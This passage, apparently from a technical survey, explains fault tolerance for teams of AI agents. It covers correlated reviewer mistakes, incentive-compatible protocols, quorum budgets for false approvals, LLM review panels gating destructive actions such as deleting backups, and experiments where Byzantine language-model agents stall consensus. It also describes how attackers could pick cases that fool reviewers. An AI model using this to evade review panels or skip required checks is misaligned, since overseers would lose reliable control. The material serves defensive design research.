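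Agents can also fail together because they persuade one another to abandon the protocol. Consensus without signatures loses its guarantee once a third of the agents have done so.

### Counting causes instead of voters

Data centre operators treat machines that share a rack or power supply as one *fault domain*, because they can all fail at once, and place copies of important data in different domains. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that vote on an action. An *epistemic fault domain* is the set of reviewers that one upstream fault can affect, such as all those who read the same monitoring data.

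The designer lists the possible causes of error and traces which reviewers each one reaches. The *structural epistemic cut* is the smallest number of causes that together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. For example, if three of five reviewers must approve and one stale data feed reaches three of them, the cut is 1. If no cause reaches more than one reviewer, the cut is 3.

Adding reviewers cannot raise the cut if the number of approvals required stays the same, because any group of reviewers that could approve the action before still can, and the same causes can still affect that group. To raise the cut, the designer has to give reviewers separate sources or require more approvals. Discovering a previously unnoticed common source can lower the cut but cannot raise it. For example, two reviewers who must both approve and who use different data services have a cut of 2. If both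 services turn out to read the same database, the cut drops to 1.

He and Yu illustrate this with a proposal to delete a copy of a database. The monitoring service falsely reports that nobody is using the copy, while three queries are running on it. Three different models that all read this report have no evidence against the deletion. If one reads the monitoring report, another the network traffic and the third the database's status, two of them have evidence that the copy is in use and can outvote the one that was misled.

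In one simulation, an action needed approval from two of three reviewers. The group approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when all three reviewers shared a corrupted source, but only 6.7% when they had separate sources. The simulation used no language model. Each reviewer's vote was a random draw, with a fixed probability of approving an unsafe action once the corrupted source reached that reviewer. For false monitoring data, that probability was 94%, which gives a group approval rate of about 99% under a two-out-of-three vote and can be calculated without a simulation. The figures confirm that the program works as designed, but they don't measure how often a real model would believe a false report.

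In He and Yu's simulation, giving the three reviewers different model labels hardly changed the result, and 96.8% of unsafe actions were still approved. But the reviewers' decisions were random draws, so the simulation cannot show whether a different real model would notice something suspicious. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing this with real models, but report no results from them.

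The cut, the smallest number of causes that can together make the team accept a wrong answer, also depends on which causes the designer lists. For three copies of one model with separate sources, under the two-out-of-three rule, the cut is 2 if the list covers only evidence but 1 if it includes a flaw in the model. Different models may also share training data, so almost any team of language models may have a cut of 1 for some mistakes. He and Yu's paper on honest quorums handles such mistakes with a separate allowance for wrong endorsements by members that follow the protocol.

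In a Byzantine protocol, no single cause of failure may affect more than f members. This applies to shared models as it does to shared operators, so each model can run at most f agents. Three models can therefore run at most 3f agents, and a team of 3f + 1 needs at least four. Four models protect the team against a flaw in one of them, but not against a mistake they all learned from the same text.

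Only joint tests can show how often members fail together, and they cannot rule out rare joint failures. If 1,000 questions produce no joint failure, the true rate may still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require. SIFT's billion-hour target, for example, amounts to about 114,000 years of operation.

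## Members who follow their own interest

Members can also abandon a protocol because following it costs them money. Suppose ten companies each run one agent in a shared approval service. The protocol requires each agent to check a document with a language model before voting to approve it, and each check costs the agent's owner $0.20. Each of the ten owners can save that money by having its agent approve documents without checking them, and usually nobody notices.

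These owners are neither correct nor Byzantine in the usual sense. If the designer counts every self-interested member as Byzantine, a group that can tolerate three Byzantine members may have ten. If the designer counts them as correct, the proof assumes that they check every document, which they will stop doing when it is in their interest to stop. Hybrid fault models don't solve this, because they also need a limit on the number of faulty members.

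The designer therefore has to make the check worth doing. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *q* the probability that a member who skips it gets caught, and *p* the penalty. Skipping pays whenever

c > q × p.

Suppose the check costs $0.20, the penalty for skipping it is $15, and an audit catches one skipped check in a hundred. The expected penalty is then $0.15, so the owner skips the check. Raising the penalty above $20, or catching two in a hundred, would make checking cheaper than skipping.

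Audits that sometimes punish the wrong member weaken the incentive to check. Suppose the audit catches 2% of skipped checks but also penalises 1% of the members who did the check. Skipping now costs $0.30 on average, while checking costs $0.35, so skipping is cheaper again. This is a risk with language models because a careful review that reaches the wrong conclusion can look the same as no review.

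### Three classes of member

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a model for services whose machines belong to different owners. It has three classes of member:

- A *Byzantine* member may do anything, for any reason, including pursuing a goal that the designer did not foresee.
- An *altruistic* member follows the protocol exactly, even when it would gain by deviating. It corresponds to the correct agent of the classical theory.
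- A *rational* member has known costs and benefits, and deviates only if that increases its net benefit.

A protocol is *incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant* if it keeps its safety and liveness properties and every rational member does best by following it exactly. Aiyer and colleagues also define a broader class, *BAR-tolerant* protocols, in which rational members may deviate from the protocol when it benefits them, but the guarantees still hold.

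"Does best" here refers to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no member gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a rational member expects the f Byzantine members to act in whatever way hurts it most. Their replicated state machine needs at least 3f + 2 members, and everyone except the f Byzantine members may be rational. A team of ten can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members, compared with three under PBFT, but the other eight no longer have to be altruists.

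### A backup service for selfish members

The state machine is a modified PBFT. A selfish primary would have no reason to process other members' commands, so the members take turns, each proposing its own command. If the proposer is slow, the others may finish the turn only by adopting its command or by recording that there was none. Otherwise the member that took over could profit by substituting its own command.

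The protocol has an extra member because the proposer has a conflict of interest. Everyone else wants a late turn to end quickly, but the proposer wants it to end with its own command and might stall to get that. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that finish the turn, which leaves 3f + 1 members to carry them out.

Other changes reduce what a member can save by deviating, or increase what it can lose:

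- A member that received no command must report this after a timeout. A short report would tempt members to send it even when they had received a long command, so the designers made it as long as the longest possible command.
- Each member stops communicating with any peer that owes it a message. With five members, a proposer needs replies from three of the other four. If it has offended one peer and the Byzantine member also ignores it, only two are left and it cannot get its command through.
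- A member whose timeout messages arrive much too early or too late must send extra messages as a "penance". The member that reports the lateness does not receive them, so reporting costs it nothing.

Aiyer and colleagues used this state machine to build BAR-B, a service in which members store encrypted pieces of one another's backups. A member that accepts a piece signs a receipt. When the owner asks for the piece back, the storing member must return it, prove that the storage period has expired, or show that the owner has since replaced it. A member recovering from a crash may instead ask for more time. Any other signed answer is a *proof of misbehaviour*, and all the members expel the sender.

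If the storing member does not answer at all, the owner has no such proof, because the request may never have arrived. The owner can then send the request through the state machine, which records either an answer or a timeout that everyone can see. This uses a lot of resources, but the threat of it is usually enough to make the storing member answer the owner directly. Members would also rather not audit one another, so the state machine requires regular audit results from each of them. A report that finds nothing is as long as a proof of misbehaviour, so a member saves nothing by covering up a fault.

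In a ten-member group that tolerates two faults, a member contributes 1.3 GB of storage to back up 1 GB. The state machine took up to 60 milliseconds per decision with five members, while PBFT took 15 milliseconds on slower hardware. Aiyer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to digital signatures, which proofs of misbehaviour require but PBFT can largely avoid.

### Removing profitable deviations one at a time

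Li, Clement and colleagues applied the model to live video in *BAR Gossip* (2006). A broadcaster sends each small piece of the stream to a few randomly chosen viewers, who pass it on by trading with random partners. This kind of protocol is called gossip. In ordinary gossip, a selfish viewer does best by receiving pieces and sending none. In a simulation, altruistic viewers began to miss many pieces once more than half the viewers were selfish.

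Random choice makes selfishness hard to detect, because a viewer that picks its partners to suit itself can claim they came up by chance. In BAR Gossip, a viewer signs the current round number and uses the signature to seed a random number generator that selects its partner. Each viewer has only one valid signature for each round, so it cannot try several to get a partner it likes. The partner can check the signature and repeat the calculation. Nobody else can predict the choice, so it still works like a random one.

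The two viewers then carry out a *balanced exchange*, in which each gives as many pieces as it receives.

| Step | Tempting deviation | Why it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a partner | Contact extra or better-placed viewers | The partner repeats the calculation and refuses |
| Compare lists of pieces | Adjust one's own list after seeing the partner's | The viewer that starts the exchange has already sent a digest of its list |
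| Compare lists of pieces | Claim pieces one does not have | The viewer would have to send a package that contradicts its signed list |
| Swap encrypted packages | Send rubbish | The sender has signed a description of the contents, and an auditor can open the package |
| Swap the keys that open them | Keep one's own key | The partner keeps asking, and receiving the requests uses up bandwidth |

Hiding pieces does not pay either, because it only reduces the number that the partner will trade.

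Li and colleagues proved that following these steps is a Nash equilibrium if each viewer considers only the current exchange. They did not prove this for a second part of the protocol, which helps viewers that have fallen behind. Those viewers may repay real pieces with junk, which is larger than real data so that sending it uses more bandwidth. Li and colleagues tested six strategies for this part. Following the protocol was about as reliable as the best alternative and used slightly less bandwidth, but a viewer might do better with an untested strategy.

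When all the viewers were selfish but did not collude, they received over 99% of the pieces on time. When 20% of the viewers were Byzantine, the others received over 93%. That is close to the limit for a usable stream. In a simulation where half the viewers colluded, Li and colleagues describe a stream with 93% of its pieces as unusable.

### When the game has a known end

The threat of expulsion works only on members that expect to gain something later. Li and colleagues therefore assume that viewers cannot predict when the stream will end. Game theorists had already shown that cooperation can depend heavily on whether players know when a game will end.

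*Secret sharing* splits a secret into n shares so that any m of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who each hold a share of the location of a pot of gold. If all the heirs are supposed to announce their shares at the same moment, withholding a share never hurts the heir who does it. Her silence cannot change what the others announce, and if exactly m − 1 others announce, she learns the location and they do not. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, point out that everyone announcing can still be a Nash equilibrium. When m is smaller than n and all the others announce, everyone learns the secret anyway, so withholding gains nothing. This equilibrium is a weak reason to expect cooperation, because withholding never hurts and sometimes helps.

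Using several rounds does not help if everyone knows which one is last. Nobody gains by revealing anything in the last round, so nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known limit on its length works when members want to learn the secret and prefer that the others don't. Consensus is usually easier because members normally benefit when their peers learn the decision too.

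Their solution is to make the end unpredictable. In a simple version with three heirs, where all three shares are needed, each tosses a coin and sends her share only if it lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If someone has cheated, the others stop for good. Otherwise the person who issued the shares issues new ones and they try again. An heir who tossed heads and withholds her share has a 1/4 chance that both others are sending theirs, so that she alone learns the secret, and a 3/4 chance of being caught with nothing. Withholding does not pay as long as

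¼ × (value of learning it alone) + ¾ × (value if nobody learns it) < value if everyone learns it.

If the last two values are 0 and 1, an heir who values learning it alone at 3 expects 0.75 from cheating and cooperates. If she values it at 5, she expects 1.25 and cheats, so the designer has to make heads less likely.

This version still has a flaw. If exactly two coins land heads, the heir with tails gets the secret alone. Halpern and Teague removed the flaw by having the heirs combine their tosses so that the number who send is never exactly two. The protocol then takes 5/α³ steps on average, where α is the probability of heads. A fair coin gives 40 steps, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time gives 320. A stronger temptation to cheat requires a lower α, which makes cooperation slower. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard* also objects that the issuer has to stay involved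 throughout.

### Coalitions

A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by one member at a time, but members can also deviate together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define three stronger properties:

- A protocol is *k-resilient* if no member of a coalition of up to k members can gain when the coalition deviates.
- It is *t-immune* if up to t members can behave in any way without making the others worse off.
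- It is *(k, t)-robust* if no member of a coalition of up to k can gain, whatever another t members do.

K-resilience rules out even a deviation that benefits only one member of a coalition, since that member might have hijacked or paid the others. Abraham and colleagues studied synchronous protocols in which members jointly compute a result from private inputs, without a trusted mediator. The size of the coalition these protocols can resist depends on what the designer knows.

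| Coalition size | What the designer must know or assume |
|---|---|
| Less than n/3 | Nobody prefers not to learn the result |
| Less than n/2 | How much members value each outcome |
| Less than n | How much members value each outcome, and that the cryptography is secure; a small gain from cheating may remain |

These limits are for t = 0. Abraham and colleagues' rules for adding t unpredictable members change the first limit to n > 3k + 3t. With a coalition of two and one unpredictable member, the group needs ten members, the same as if all three were Byzantine, but here the other seven may also be selfish. If the designer knows how much members value each outcome, the rules give n > 2k + 3t, so eight members are enough.

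Even a trusted mediator could not make members give their true inputs. Suppose three members each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the number of ones is odd. A member who lies about its digit can reverse the answer it receives to get the truth, while the others believe the wrong answer. In such cases, an incentive to follow the protocol does not make the result correct.

### When the payoffs change

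All these guarantees depend on the designer knowing what members want. *Rationality-proof consensus* (2018) argues that members with unforeseen incentives are still tolerable, because they count as Byzantine. But f then has to cover broken machines, attackers, colluding members and everyone whose interests the designer misjudged. All the members may share an unforeseen interest.

Bribes can make it profitable for members to skip checks. In the approval service, suppose the penalty is $15 and audits catch 2% of skipped checks, with no false accusations. Skipping a check saves a member $0.20 and costs $0.30 in expected penalties, so a bribe of $0.11 makes skipping profitable. An attacker could buy all ten approvals for $1.10. To prevent this, the expected penalty must exceed the saving plus the largest bribe anyone would offer, so it has to grow with the value of the decision to an attacker.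 *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) adapts to the BAR model an equilibrium concept that covers deviations by groups, but any such analysis still has to include the payments members actually receive.

Altruists could make up for weak incentives, but there may be few of them. Abraham and colleagues cite studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella, in which almost 70% of users shared nothing and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. *Achieving State Machine Replication without Honest Players* (2020) points out that some proofs that a protocol is an equilibrium assume some members always follow it. Those proofs don't apply if every member is either rational or Byzantine.

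One answer to these objections is to collect the penalty in advance. If each member locks up a deposit, as stakeholders do on some blockchains, and gets it back only after a final audit, it has something to lose even in the last round. The deposit also sets a known minimum on what a proven cheat loses, so the designer can guess less about how much members value the service. The designer still has to estimate what they could gain elsewhere, though, and a deposit large enough to outweigh the biggest bribe may keep poorer members out.

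A member also loses its deposit only for misconduct that others can prove. Two contradictory signed votes are proof, and so is a stored file that no longer matches its receipt. A reviewer that signs "I found no problems" without reading the document leaves no such evidence. A designer could require the reviewer to submit the output of specified tests, which others can rerun, but then ordinary software could do the review. For open-ended judgement, q may remain close to zero, in which case no reasonable deposit would be enough.

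### Language models as rational members

None of these theorems or experiments involves a language model, so it remains open whether language-model agents respond to penalties as rational members would. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a member knows its costs, compares them with its expected losses, and follows the protocol if the protocol is an equilibrium. A model told "you will lose your deposit if you skip this check" may comply because it tends to follow instructions, and might comply just as often if the penalty were one cent. Such a model behaves more like an altruist, or like a Byzantine member once an attacker's instructions reach it, and the size of the penalty does not control its behavior in either case.

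Training that includes penalties could make an AI model more sensitive to them. But the model would have learned from particular penalties and particular chances of being caught, and it might not adjust to new ones. The BAR model also requires a known utility function, and an AI model's objectives may be unclear even to its developer.

The company that runs the agent fits the definition of a rational member better than the agent does, because the company pays for the model calls and owns the deposit. It also chooses the model and the prompt, and can replace an expensive checker with a cheap one. Penalties can therefore discourage the company from cutting costs, even if the model does not understand them. They are less effective against mistakes that the company cannot foresee or prevent, so the group still has to count agents that make such mistakes as Byzantine.

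A designer who wants to rely on the model's own response to incentives could test that response by keeping the task the same and varying the gain from skipping a step, the penalty and the stated chance of detection. A rational agent would start to skip the step at about the point where the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and would not respond to rewording that left the numbers unchanged. If rewording the instructions changes how often the model complies more than a tenfold increase in the penalty does, an equilibrium proof is little help in predicting how that model will behave.

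## Why every guarantee needs a definition of correct behaviour

An audit can penalise a member for skipping a check only if someone has defined the check. Fault tolerance likewise needs a definition, because an agent is faulty when it departs from its algorithm. Without a written algorithm, nobody can count the faulty agents, and a promise to tolerate f of them has no definite meaning.

Suppose seven language-model agents are told to "review this deployment plan and vote on it." One reads every page, misjudges a risk and approves. Another approves after reading only the title. A third rejects the plan because it would have chosen a different supplier. All three voted, and all three reviewed the plan in some sense. Calling the second agent faulty means applying a rule, such as "read the whole plan", that the instruction doesn't contain.

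The designer has to decide how much the rules cover. If they cover only the voting procedure, such as sending one signed vote per round, all three agents are correct, and a quorum protocol guarantees only that the group records a single result. If the rules also include "approve only plans that keep the service running", every agent that approves a harmful plan is faulty, even if it read the plan carefully, and f has to be large enough to include them all. A designer who claims the guarantee under these broader rules must also count faults by them.

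### Programs, prompts and rewards

A programmed replica's specification is its program. Another machine can check the replica by running the same program from the same state with the same commands, and a different result reveals a fault. A replica that faithfully executes a buggy program still counts as correct.

A prompt is only a request, and readers can disagree about whether an answer complied with it. If a designer avoided this disagreement by treating the model itself, with its weights and prompt, as the algorithm, whatever the model did would be correct by definition, even obeying instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. Only machines that ran a different model or altered its output would count toward f.

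In reinforcement learning, an agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to collect more *reward*, a numerical score for what happens. The reward ranks outcomes, but it doesn't identify the right action in each situation. A reward for punctuality is equally low whether a warehouse robot arrives late because it made a mistake or because it slowed down to avoid a collision.

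The designer could define a correct robot as one that follows the best possible policy. Nobody knows that policy for most tasks, and trained agents nearly always fall short of it, so the whole team would count as faulty. If the designer instead uses the trained network as the standard, a bad habit learned in training counts as correct, as with the language model. That standard also changes with every update if the robots keep learning while they work.

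### Conditions on the decision

Agents that follow their algorithm perfectly can still agree on something useless. In the definition of consensus, only the validity condition rules out any decisions. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, treat a validity condition as a list of the acceptable decisions for every possible set of correct agents and their proposals.

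| Validity condition | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If no agent is faulty and all propose the same value, they decide it | Any decision once a single agent is faulty |
| Strong (unanimous) | If all correct agents propose the same value, they decide it | Any decision once two correct agents disagree |
| Correct-proposal | Some correct agent proposed the decided value | A bad value that one correct agent proposed |
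| External | The decided value passes a fixed check | Any value that passes, whoever proposed it |

The first three conditions compare the decision only with the agents' proposals. If all the correct agents propose the same mistake, strong validity requires the group to adopt it.

Civit and colleagues worked out which conditions a group can guarantee in a partially synchronous network if its members make no random choices. A group of 3f or fewer members can guarantee only a condition that some fixed answer always satisfies. As the proof about signed messages showed, a Byzantine B can make A and C decide different values while their messages to each other are delayed. A group of three can prevent this only if B and C decide the same value when A is silent as A and B decide when C is silent, whatever anyone proposes. C cannot distinguish a silent A from a slow one, so the group may also decide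 that value when all three are correct. The value must therefore always be acceptable.

In a group of n agents, where n is more than 3f, an agent can safely wait for only n − f proposals. Some of those proposals may come from Byzantine agents, and some of the missing agents may be correct. Civit and colleagues proved that such a group can guarantee a condition exactly when a program can always find a decision that is acceptable in every situation consistent with the proposals received.

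A team that must adopt a correct agent's proposal needs more agents as the number of options grows. Suppose there are four agents, one of them possibly Byzantine. A proposes *restart*, B *roll back* and C *wait*, while D's message is late. Any one of A, B and C may be Byzantine, so any option might have no correct supporter, and no decision is safe. Five agents are enough for three options, because among any four proposals at least two match, and at least one of those two is from a correct agent. By the same reasoning, choosing among *m* options with up to *f* Byzantine agents requires more than (*m* + 1)*f* agents in total. With ten options and one Byzantine agent, that means at least twelve. If the proposals are free text, the options are unlimited and no team is large enough.

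### A check that everyone evaluates alike

External validity can rule out a mistake that every agent shares, because the check does not depend on what the agents propose. Blockchains use it to reject payments that spend the same money twice. Civit and colleagues left it out of their classification because their framework assumes that agents can produce any value themselves, but a server cannot produce a payment that only a customer can sign. They sketch an extension, which they describe as incomplete.

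External validity also requires that every correct agent get the same result from the check. Even ordinary code may not ensure this. In He and Yu's example, two validators run different software versions, and one may treat a wildcard in a cloud access rule as covering subfolders while the other does not.

Suppose each of four agents checks an action before approving it, and the group needs three approvals to act. An action passes A's and B's checks but fails C's. D, which is Byzantine, also approves it, shows the three approvals only to A, and then stops responding. A acts. To stay consistent with A, C has to accept the three signed approvals in place of its own check. If C refuses, the group is stuck, because without D it needs A, B and C to make up three votes.

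He and Yu's protocol makes this substitution for every agent. A set of q signed approvals of one action, based on the same evidence, forms a *certificate*. The consensus protocol checks only that the certificate is complete, which ordinary code can do identically everywhere. But a complete certificate shows only that q agents approved the action.

### Honest quorums that approve the wrong thing

In a July 2026 paper, He and Yu call it the *Honest Quorum Problem* when enough agents approve an invalid action to complete a certificate, even though all of them follow the voting protocol. "Honest" here means only that an agent follows that protocol.

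*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an earlier paper by He and Yu (2026), describes a plausible hypothetical case in which an agent has to free disk space on a database system. The agent finds a backup directory named "active", assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, and proposes to delete the contents. The directory actually holds the only restore points in use. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so a replicated service would delete the files on every copy. If the reviewers misread the name in the same way, they would approve the deletion without breaking any rule of the protocol.

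No rule that looks only at votes can prevent this. The rule must accept some pattern of signed votes, or it would never approve anything. Reviewers could cast exactly those votes for the deletion in two systems, only one of which has a second copy of the restore points. The rule would approve both deletions, and one would destroy the only copy. Requiring unanimity or giving some reviewers more weight doesn't help, because the votes would still be the same in both systems.

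The proof allows the reviewers' mistakes to coincide in any way, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for a team whose mistakes have been measured. He and Yu list four ways to connect votes to facts, and develop the last: a program that decides validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many agents approve the same invalid action.

### Budgets for mistakes

He and Yu count agents that break the voting protocol in f, and give the mistakes of the others, their *epistemic faults*, two separate budgets:

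- *e* limits false approvals. It is the smallest number for which the chance that more than e protocol-following agents approve any one invalid action in the workload is at most δ.
- *u* limits unusable votes. It is the equivalent number for valid actions that agents wrongly reject, abstain on, answer too late or answer in a form the software cannot match. The permitted chance of exceeding it is ε.

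The number of approvals required, q, then has to meet three conditions:

- **Validity: q > f + e.** An invalid action can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken ones.
- **Agreement: 2q − n > f.** This is the usual quorum overlap. Mistaken agents do not appear in this condition because they do not sign twice.
- **Liveness: q ≤ n − f − u.** A valid action must be able to pass while f agents are silent and u votes are unusable.

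The table applies the conditions to ten agents, of which two may be Byzantine.

| Approvals required (q) | Can two conflicting actions both pass? | Largest e | Largest u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | No | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | No | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 6 | None, because two silent agents block everything |

With q set to 7, the group can tolerate four false approvals and one unusable vote from the eight agents that follow the protocol. If a fifth agent falsely approves an invalid action, the two Byzantine agents can supply the remaining approvals and the action passes. If two of the eight abstain on a good action, only six can approve it, and the Byzantine agents can block it by withholding their votes.

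Treating every mistaken agent as Byzantine would take 3(f + e) + 1 members, or 19 in this case, so using separate budgets requires nine fewer agents. But e depends on the particular team, and nine more copies of the same model would probably repeat its mistakes. If one cause can mislead all the protocol-following agents more often than δ allows, e equals n − f, and q would have to be larger than the whole group.

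He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven agents, one of which may be Byzantine. If all seven are copies of one model, e = 5 and u = 2, so validity requires all seven approvals while liveness permits at most four, and no value of q meets both conditions. A mixed team has e = 2 and u = 1, and works only if q = 5.

### Can anyone measure the budgets?

The three conditions follow from simple counting, so the proposal depends on whether a designer can find trustworthy values for e and u. Finding them takes a large set of test cases with known right answers, which means the designer must define correct behaviour at least for those tests.

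He and Yu's definition of e is also stricter than the method in their worked example. The definition concerns the chance that any invalid action in the workload exceeds e, while the example allows up to 5% of test cases to do so. If 5% of invalid actions exceed e, and these events are independent, a team that receives ten invalid actions has a 40% chance of receiving at least one that does. Keeping the overall chance to 5% across 500 invalid actions would require a rate of about 0.01% per action. To show this with 95% confidence, a designer would need about 30,000 invalid test cases, none of which exceeded e.

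An attacker can make the measured rate irrelevant by choosing the cases. Suppose the ten-agent team is tested on 1,000 invalid actions, and only five are approved by six of the eight protocol-following agents. That is 0.5% of cases, well below 5%, so the estimate of e could still be 4. An attacker who finds those five actions, perhaps by trying many on the same models, can submit only those. With the two Byzantine votes, each would receive eight approvals and pass.

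He and Yu acknowledge this and suggest either setting e by the worst case an attacker could submit or counting agents an attacker can influence as part of f. Either choice could use up the whole allowance for a team of similar language models. They also recommend that estimates expire after about 30 days, or immediately if a model, its tools or its data sources change. Until someone repeats the tests, the system should require n − f approvals or ask a person.

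Both researchers list OpenKedge.io as their affiliation and present the budgets as the theory behind their own framework for controlling AI agents. Anyone can check the counting by hand, so their stake in the framework matters mainly for the claim that the budgets are practical to measure. Their paper reports no measured budgets for any real team.

### Writing a specification

The most direct specification is an executable check. If ordinary code can decide whether an action is valid, and every agent runs the same version, e and u are both zero and the classical 3f + 1 members are enough. But such checks often cover only part of what matters. In He and Yu's experiment on cloud operations, fixed rules let through 34.7% of unsafe actions. The rules examined the request and some metadata, but not the evidence about the system's state.

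A proof can cover every possible input, which tests usually cannot. Any agent can run the same proof checker and get the same result, but the checker confirms only the stated theorem. For example, if the theorem is that a program always returns a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the input's items.

*Typed action contracts* limit what an agent can request. In He and Yu's version, an agent fills in a form instead of writing a free-form command. The form names the resource, an operation such as "prune files", its parameters, and *invariants*, which are conditions that must still hold after the operation. Ordinary code can then reject any operation that isn't on the list of allowed operations.

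Their sample contract deletes backup files older than 30 days, and one of its invariants requires at least one backup volume to exist. Deleting every file on the volume would satisfy that invariant, because the empty volume would still exist. In their design, the proposing agent also writes the invariants, so an agent that overlooks a danger is likely to leave out the condition that would have caught it. A person who knows the system could instead write a fixed set of invariants for each type of operation.

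*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (SQA) has a panel of language models judge the contract. The reviewers run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They see read-only data and sign their votes, and some roles can veto an action. Riskier actions go to larger panels, with up to seven reviewers in the experiment. Only a separate program, the gate, can carry out the action. It recalculates which reviewers should have been on the panel and checks their signatures.

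He and Yu offer a proof that no action gets through without valid approval from the selected panel, provided that every action must pass through the gate and the gate's keys are secure. They only estimate how often the actions the panel approves are safe.

To make that estimate, they generated 500 scenarios from templates and tested the system on 120 unsafe and 250 safe ones, five times each.

| Method | Unsafe actions approved |
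|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% |
| Single agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% |
| SQA | 0.3% |

SQA's result corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. SQA also wrongly rejected 3.1% of safe actions. The one-model panel used a compact model, while SQA could also draw on two larger ones, so better models may explain part of the difference. In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were fully correlated, SQA approved 8.4% of unsafe actions.

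The scores also come only from cases that had a specification. He and Yu used ordinary code to label each scenario as safe or unsafe from its full description, then checked the labels themselves. They left 40 ambiguous scenarios out of the main results because these had no clear right answer. A program with the same information could therefore have judged every scored case. Writing such a program for all real requests would be much harder because they don't come from templates, but the experiment does not show how well the panel judges cases that no program could label.

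### Tasks without a specification

Some of those ambiguous cases are only missing a fact. In one, an agent wants to replace a database password, but the evidence does not show whether the programs that use the password are ready for the change. The action can be judged once someone finds out whether they are, so the right response is to wait or ask.

For a forecast or a hiring decision, the group has to act before it can learn the right answer. A designer can estimate e from past mistakes, but the agents cannot check whether today's decision is another mistake.

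Other tasks have no agreed standard. If agents must choose between funding a park and a library, or pick the better of two essays, an agent that disagrees with the majority has not made an identifiable error. Here f can still denote the number of agents that break the voting protocol, but e has no meaning because no choice is invalid.

A designer can still specify part of such a task. The rules might forbid exceeding the budget or require a named person to approve the result. Consensus can then guarantee that the group follows these rules, but it does not prevent a poor choice that they allow.

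## Whether language-model agents reach agreement unaided

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked teams of language models to agree on a number without giving them an algorithm. Any member's number would do, so the task required no judgement about quality, and ordinary code could check whether the team had agreed.

Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short public explanation, read everyone's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Byzantine agents could propose any number and argue for it dishonestly, but they could not send different messages to different agents, impersonate others or suppress messages. Berdoz and colleagues call the other agents "honest", meaning only that their prompts told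 them to seek agreement. A game ended in *valid consensus* if all honest agents held the same number and at least one had started with it.

The first 600 runs had no Byzantine agents, and only 41.6% of them ended in valid consensus.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the smaller model | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, the larger model | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
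| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Teams of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Teams of sixteen, both models | 33.3% |

### A task that one fixed rule solves

Without Byzantine agents, a simple program would have succeeded every time. Each agent would propose its starting number and then adopt the lowest proposal. All the agents have the same list of proposals, so they would agree after one round, and the lowest proposal would always be an honest agent's starting number. Adopting the highest proposal, or the first agent's, would work just as well.

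The models had difficulty because they all had to choose the same rule. Their prompt told them to look for the number that most agents were proposing, but four agents with random numbers usually start with four different ones. Trying to cooperate can even prevent agreement. If A proposes 12 and B proposes 30, and each adopts the other's number, they still disagree in the next round. A classical algorithm avoids this because its designer has already chosen one rule for every agent. The experiment therefore shows how well these models can find a common rule through discussion, not whether consensus is possible.

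The effect of the warning is harder to interpret. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as not mentioning Byzantine agents, but the prompt in their appendix states that there are none and tells the agents to trust one another, so some of the improvement may come from that reassurance. The prompt with the warning is also inconsistent. It states in one place that all agents must propose the same number and in another that only the honest ones must, so an agent that sees one proposal that differs from the rest cannot tell whether to stop or keep waiting.

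### Stalled teams

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a team of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. They report that even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number.

The rules of the game favoured this outcome. Berdoz and colleagues told the Byzantine agents in their prompt that they would win if the deadline passed without agreement, and that voting to continue was usually best. With three or four Byzantine agents, the team had eleven or twelve members, so stopping took eight votes. If the Byzantine agents all voted to continue, every honest agent had to vote to stop in the same round. An attacker that wanted the team to adopt a particular number would have behaved differently, and Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one Byzantine strategy.

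### A validity rule that small teams cannot guarantee

Once a Byzantine agent is present, no algorithm could have guaranteed valid consensus in these teams. The scoring rule is the correct-proposal condition in the classification by Civit and colleagues. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that the number of correct agents this condition requires depends on how many values are possible. Siu, Chin and Yang (1998), in *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types*, give a formula. In a synchronous network with *m* possible values and up to *f* Byzantine agents, the team needs

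n > max(m, 3) × f.

There are 51 whole numbers from 0 to 50, so a team needs at least 52 members to tolerate one Byzantine agent and 205 to tolerate four. The largest team that Berdoz and colleagues tested with Byzantine agents had twelve members.

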